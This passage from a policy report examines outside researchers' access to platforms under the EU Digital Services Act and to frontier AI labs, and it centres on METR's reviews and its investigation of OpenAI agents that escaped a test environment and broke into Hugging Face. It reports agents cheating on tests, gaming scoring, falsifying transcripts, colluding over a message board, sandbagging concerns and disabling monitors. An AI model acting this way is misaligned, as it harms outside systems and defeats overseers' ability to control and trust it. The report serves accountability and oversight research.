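The Commission enforces both rights of access. In December 2025 it issued its first penalty under the act, fining X €120 million over researchers' access to data, misleading "verified" badges and an inadequate archive of ads. The Commission objected that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate under similar terms.

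In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the decision. The plan covers researchers' access to data, according to StartupCafe's *UE aprobă planul de măsuri al platformei X* (2026). But many researchers doubted that the changes companies had made under pressure would give them reliable data at scale.

The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that both had restricted researchers' access to public data. Both companies disputed this (Tar, 2025, *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals*). Meta said that it had changed its data access tools since the act came into force and was confident that they complied (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). In early December 2026 the Commission accepted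 binding commitments from Meta on how people report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. These commitments settle separate complaints from the October 2025 findings and do not by themselves give researchers better access.

TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in conflict with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two. Platforms have made this argument for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Keys to the Kingdom* describes companies citing the GDPR, and its supposed lack of clarity, to justify not sharing data with independent researchers.

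The privacy concern has some basis. Even a public post can reveal a person's politics or sexuality, and a record of everything someone saw on TikTok is far more intimate. When the Commission was preparing the rules for private data, platforms also argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly, and they could point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But Bruns notes in his summary of Weller's talk that the same platforms regularly sell data. That makes it hard to believe that no outsider can be trusted with it, although a particular university may still lack adequate security. For private data, the act addresses this by requiring applicants to demonstrate their security to a regulator, which Goanta and Iamnitchi found difficult. Privacy is a much weaker justification for X's fees or TikTok's quotas on access to public posts.

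The US government opposes the fine on X. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called it an attack on American technology companies, and the government has since announced that it will join X's legal challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The evidence that the act singles out American companies is limited. Nearly half of the companies on the Commission's list are not American, as Peers points out, and the Commission has fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. But American companies own most of the large social networks that researchers want to study, so a victory for X would weaken the right to data access where demand for it is greatest.

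## Testing frontier models at the developer's invitation

The access rights in the Digital Services Act do not cover AI models, and outsiders have usually needed the developer's invitation to test a frontier model before its release.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

METR, the non-profit that refuses payment from developers, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models by agreement with developers. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under an earlier name.

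The evaluator typically signs a confidentiality agreement, then queries the unreleased model over the internet, much as a business customer would. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer usually does not share its training methods or data.

Developers and evaluators negotiate any further access. Some evaluators can read the model's reasoning or internal documents, while others get a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute such versions, along with unfinished safeguards and the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks its product for misuse. In 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards and with a live internet connection, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

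Four recent engagements show how much the terms vary:

| Engagement | What the evaluator saw | What it lacked | Time | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | The model before release, some of its reasoning, and OpenAI's answers about its training | A way to check those answers | About four weeks | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Apollo Research on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Two early versions of the model | Time to design new tests | Less than two weeks before release | Anthropic published the outcome in its own document |
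| METR on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (2026) | Internal models, their reasoning, and private evidence about safeguards | Coverage of indirect sabotage, which was out of scope | A one-month assessment window | Companies approved which private evidence METR could use |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report (2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Any evidence beyond the report | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |

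Apollo had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. According to the system card, the document in which Anthropic published the model's test results, Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo thought better experiments would take a long time to build, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic did not need one to release the model, and did so on 5 February.

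### What METR had to take on trust about GPT-5

In August 2025, METR published its assessment of whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond anyone's control or sabotaging its developer. METR estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes, and thought a model would need to be far more capable to pose these dangers.

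This reasoning fails if the model was deliberately doing badly. To check, METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces, the text the model writes while working on a problem, because a plan to fail a test might well appear there. Several traces mentioned that GPT-5 was being tested, and one included a correct guess that the tester was METR. METR still judged that the model was not hiding enough ability to change the conclusion.

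But the traces are poor evidence if the developer has trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, and an evaluator cannot easily tell from the traces whether this has happened. METR therefore gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, and the answers made METR more confident in what it had read. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI released three months later, METR said it had relied on OpenAI's assurances that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that there was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or tamper with tests.

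METR could not verify these statements, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's honesty. Written assurances are still better than no answers, because a false one could seriously damage the company if it came out later. An embedded evaluator, or anyone else who could read the training records, would not need to rely on them.

METR tested GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had taken out: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI six days before the launch. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't confirm that, and the checklist is the part an outside expert would most want to examine. OpenAI kept the same power to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,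 a model METR judged a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### Looking inside four companies

Testing a model just before its public release misses the period when the developer's own staff are already using it. During that time, the model may run as an agent that writes the company's code and has access to its computers. METR studied the risks of this internal use in early 2026, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission.

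METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means by setting the agents eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also drew on a test in which agents rebuild a complex program without seeing the original code. According to METR (2026), agents could complete some versions of this task that would take a person weeks. METR assessed motive by collecting real incidents of misbehaviour and rating how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. It assessed opportunity by examining whether the companies' safeguards would catch an agent that tried to cause harm.

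METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one that would be hard to shut down. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports 44 incidents. It also reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and that monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. The last figure may overstate how well the monitors would perform in practice, since a real agent might time its bad behaviour more carefully than the scenarios' designers did.

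The wider access let METR compare misbehaviour and safeguards across companies and study models that customers had never used, neither of which it could have done by testing a single public model. METR later said that the breadth and depth of the access had let it set limits on how large the risk could be without some of its earlier caveats. The assessment still left out agents that undermine human control indirectly, for example by quietly doing poor safety research.

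Each company also received a private report. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used in the public report. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can use such a statement to tell whether they are seeing most of the evidence or a small part of it.

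### The review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models and has asked METR to review several of them. The August 2026 edition considers, among other dangers, whether a model with bad goals could do catastrophic harm in a high-stakes setting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. These include that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment (the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

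METR published its review on 20 October. Beyond the public report, the three reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version, which contained material missing from the public one. They could therefore check whether the argument held together and whether the public version gave a fair impression of it, but not whether the internal version was accurate.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the catastrophic risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mostly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good values. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

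A finding of low risk is less reassuring when it depends on the model being too weak to do much damage, because it may no longer hold as soon as a stronger model arrives. A company that keeps risk low through good safeguards can hope to do so again with its next model. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

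The withheld material also changed what METR thought of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers of the public version could learn that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. Anthropic removed details of specific weaknesses to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models, which is a good reason, because a model that had read about the gaps could exploit them. But after reading the examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody beyond Anthropic would have known without an outside reader.

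Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

### Anthropic's response and the November redactions

Anthropic does not seem to have publicly answered the criticisms of its misalignment section. Five days before the review came out, though, it had announced a change that addressed one of the review's main limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the private material and publish their evidence and reasoning.

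Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, but it kept the right to make redactions.

That right soon proved important. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a central question for anyone worried that AI development might run out of control. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but according to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from learning anything confidential that would speed up their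 own work.

In October the company could have blocked the report, but it cut nothing. In November, after promising closer access, it removed most of the best evidence from another report. The two reports dealt with different secrets. Details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals, and publishing them might accelerate the race that safety advocates want to slow. Still, METR wrote that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

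METR did obtain one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know how much is missing, which was not true of the audit of HireVue's hiring software.

A companion review shows why it helps to have someone read both the public and private versions of a company's report. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. The private report's central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure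 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public version could mislead readers even if every sentence in it was true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

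### What companies have gained by opening up voluntarily

Voluntary access can start quickly. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators and had let METR in by mid-October. By contrast, the EU's procedure for access to private platform data had produced no approvals in nearly 11 months. A developer can also widen access mid-project if the evaluator asks a good question, without waiting for a regulator to decide whether the law covers the added access.

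Staff may speak more openly to an evaluator who can't fine their employer. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let it interview staff (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages withheld from the public, got answers to about two dozen questions and gave its opinion of the redactions. Nobody has compared what staff told METR with what they would tell an inspector with legal powers, so it is hard to tell how much they disclosed out of goodwill and how much simply because they were asked.

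There is better evidence that outside testers help companies find faults. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Another METR employee, working with someone from the research group Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI in autumn 2026, also with results. In 2025, government testers at CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

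Even preparing for a review can expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

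The same incidents show that outside testers can cause harm. One evaluation partner built the tests in all four cases, and a faulty setup connected the models to the open internet. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing it, and the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Developers therefore have reason to be selective about who gets a model without safeguards.

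Developers also need to know that an evaluator can keep information confidential. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Despite these precautions, METR reported in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

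### Depending on the next invitation

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to that developer's next model. This risk matters even if the developer never makes a threat, because the evaluator knows the company can choose someone else, offer less time or stop replying.

METR does not depend on developers for income. It takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive losing any one developer's goodwill. But METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR uses these for general research and engineering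 as well as evaluations. It could probably buy tokens for public models with its funding, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

The same page lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR worked on 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR can test a closed model without an invitation once customers can use it, but by then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

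*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also points to social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends or other strong connections at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with ties as close as some of these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

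The criticism describes METR's powers fairly, and METR has said in the past that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. But the criticism is less convincing as a prediction of what METR will publish. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that the risk from automated research was very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic planned changes to the public report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took account of those changes. Anthropic then invited METR back to review the August report, received more harsh criticism, and gave METR more access than before.

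This record shows that one developer has tolerated criticism from one well-known evaluator. Anthropic would have drawn attention by dropping METR in late 2026, particularly while publicly calling for stronger outside assessment. A small, little-known organisation would have less protection. Outsiders also cannot see which projects a developer never offered, or what an evaluator decided to leave out of its report.

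Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether the conclusions follow. This would make it easier to catch an evaluator that went easy on a company. In her view, METR came close to this standard in its investigation of an OpenAI security incident in August 2026. Outside scientists can do much less of this checking when most of the important evidence is removed, as it was in November.

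METR has not yet concluded that the risk from an Anthropic model is high, which would be a harder test of these arrangements. Its harshest criticisms have been about the quality of the company's evidence, and in both reviews of the August report it still agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic would have far more to lose by letting METR publish a finding of high risk, and METR would have no power to stop the company from using or releasing the model.

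## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR investigated a break-in that AI agents had carried out the month before. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's models, had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

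OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. As Platformer points out, the company did not have to make so much detail public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators describe the terms of their investigation at length, so readers can see what OpenAI controlled and how that control affected the findings.

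### What the two sides agreed

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no fee, as is its policy, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, which went back to May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

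The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate with one another?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

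OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was fair even though it could have shifted blame from the company to the outside researchers who designed the test. The designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The team could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI had a good security reason to do this, but it also prevented anyone outside the company from testing whether the model would take part in a similar attack again.

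The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for evidence. They asked for datasets, which OpenAI's staff collected. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board the agents had used. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### How two more visits changed the findings

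On the first visit, the team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the broader datasets they would need to be more certain they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to go ahead with the data they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the complete records would take much longer, and invited the investigators back to spend more time with the existing data.

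During the second visit, the team took 100 messages at random from the message board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The team searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them and found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six of the 15, then repeated the search with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

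OpenAI's own check confirmed that the evidence it had selected left out most of the attack. The company then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board, collected a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, and invited the team back a third time. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely source for nearly all the rest. METR concluded that the team now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

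The fuller records changed the report. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, but after the third they could describe large joint projects and identify the agents that organised them. They also corrected a basic misreading. A name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was usually the name of an agent.

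The third visit mattered most for the question about concealment, one of the seven agreed questions. The team discovered that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, apparently in small experiments, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its answer on concealment would have lacked a major finding, and readers would not have known that some of the investigators' main evidence was unreliable.

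The early evidence could mislead even if OpenAI acted in good faith. OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which is a sensible way to find the most relevant ones quickly. But investigators who see only what the company selected can't tell what it left out. The auditors of New York's hiring software had the same problem when clients or vendors supplied the records. Here, the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board. A future agreement could require the company to provide a second record for this purpose and explain how it chose the first.

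The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's word for some facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also said it had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the system hosting the board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

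### Reading the evidence with OpenAI's model

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading, which Semafor attributes to a shortage of people and time. These agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the investigators to examine and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but often had to defer to the agents.

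The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents could also be too generous. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials and disguised a malicious change as something harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacking agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board used by the other agents taking part in the same attack.

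More troublingly, METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol would mislead investigators on other agents' behalf. The model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents had knowingly cooperated with others in activity that was out of bounds. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. This weakens one of the report's more reassuring findings, that agents only rarely seemed to want to hide from people rather than from automated checks, because that finding rests largely on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also worried about the opposite bias, that the model had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

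A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers. That model might have analyzed the transcripts less well, but it would have been less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases.

Because the team used OpenAI's model, OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work. It first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The model's safety filters also interfered with the analysis, because the transcripts were full of hacking, until OpenAI gave the team a version without them. Goyal and colleagues' argument that audit rules should specify computing power applies here too, because a less cooperative company could hand over every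 document and still severely hinder an investigation by keeping the limits low.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. It sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

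The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. Paraphrase is a poor substitute because the agents' reasoning was often terse and hard to interpret. The investigators marked the paraphrases and showed where they were guessing. They left out one passage because they were so unsure of its meaning that a paraphrase would have seemed too precise. Another expert might have read the original differently but has no way to check it.

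OpenAI also redacted some of the investigators' reasoning. The investigators calculated that 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board was missing from the records because of system resets, but said this overstated how much activity was lost and estimated the loss at 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their explanation, so readers have to take the lower figure on trust. OpenAI also redacted information about how it had trained and used the main model.

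The investigators had one protection against misleading cuts, a redaction summary statement on the front page. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to mention it in the text, the investigators would have disclosed that in the statement. They wrote that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Redwood Research's own edition of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has the same statement at the top.

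The statement does not cover changes of emphasis or tone. In a footnote, the investigators admitted they had been aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

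The footnote is direct evidence of a pressure that METR's critics could previously only infer. The pressure remained even though the investigators refused a fee. Their concern was partly for the public, since a report that scared off every other developer might leave people knowing less about the next incident. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher. A public record of the changes OpenAI requested, even with the secrets removed, would have let them judge. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to keep a company's objections on record would serve much the same purpose.

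### What outsiders did not examine

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period than the outside investigation and includes the company's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

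OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An outside investigator would want to know who saw those signals, what they understood and why testing resumed so quickly. The agreement with METR and Redwood ruled out assessing OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was also out of scope.

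One of those claims is that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check this, but they did say that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. This gave OpenAI outside technical help with the break-in, but the advisers were working for OpenAI as consultants. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside team described the instructions in general terms and said they made clear that agents should use only the intended method.

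Still, the outside report corrected many news accounts, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed the news accounts might have focused on hiding the answers better, which would not have solved the problem. The investigators were able to learn the agents' aim because OpenAI let them read the agents' unedited reasoning, which no outsider could have obtained without the company's help.

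### METR's own proposal for such investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how companies should investigate serious misbehaviour by their agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would establish what had happened and then look for the causes in the model's training.

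The terms METR accepted the next day, even after OpenAI improved them, fell well short of this:

| | METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July, but only on the third visit |
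| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Causes in training | Search the training data for similar incidents and, for a deeper study, remove parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Worse behaviour | Find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Planned fixes | Judge whether they address the causes | Out of scope |
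| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble ones in the proposal, and nearly all of them concern what happened. The proposed questions that were left out concern why it happened and whether it could happen again. METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report fits that description. It appeared five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and a full study of the model's training could hardly have been finished that quickly. But a quick first report is most useful if a deeper one follows, and that would require OpenAI to reopen access to a model it had locked away.

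### A precedent or a warning

The investigators praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answering their questions and sharing more data when asked. According to Forlini, METR said publicly that the arrangement "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". The praise is understandable, because when METR tested GPT-5 a year earlier, OpenAI showed it only some of the model's reasoning.

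Critics thought calling the investigation "independent" was too generous. They praised the investigators' work but objected that the team was far too small and the scope too narrow, particularly because it excluded the days when agents were inside OpenAI's own systems. They also argued that OpenAI would get credit for openness while keeping the power to edit the report and to decide whether any outside investigators came back. Some wanted investigations more like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence from an airline or manufacturer after a plane crash and writes its own conclusions.

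The critics are right about the terms, but the third visit complicates their case. OpenAI could have published after two days with a thin, tentative outside report, and METR had offered to go ahead on that basis. Instead, OpenAI put more staff time and computing power into improving the investigation, and the report became longer and more alarming as a result. The precedent's weakness is that another company could stop after the first two days and still truthfully say that it had invited the same investigators.

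Others have since tried to get answers without being invited. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the breach. Hawley later said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify at a hearing on 30 September, as *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the incident broke the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

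If the case goes ahead, the group's lawyers may be able to demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, including about the warnings in May and June. Senate committees can also issue subpoenas. Lawyers and senators could use these powers to examine the decisions that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, though they would need expert help to interpret the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted. These powers could also make voluntary access harder to get, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to tell invited investigators less.

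## The Illinois audit law

No American law required OpenAI to give METR or any other outside auditor access after the Hugging Face break-in. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. No other American law requires such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

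### What the auditor checks

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

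The auditor examines compliance with one part of the act, Section 10, which requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles risks from its own internal use of models. The developer must then follow its framework. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

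Each developer largely sets the standard for its own audit, because it writes the framework it is audited against. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that makes ambitious promises. A developer could also weaken its framework before the first audit, although it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

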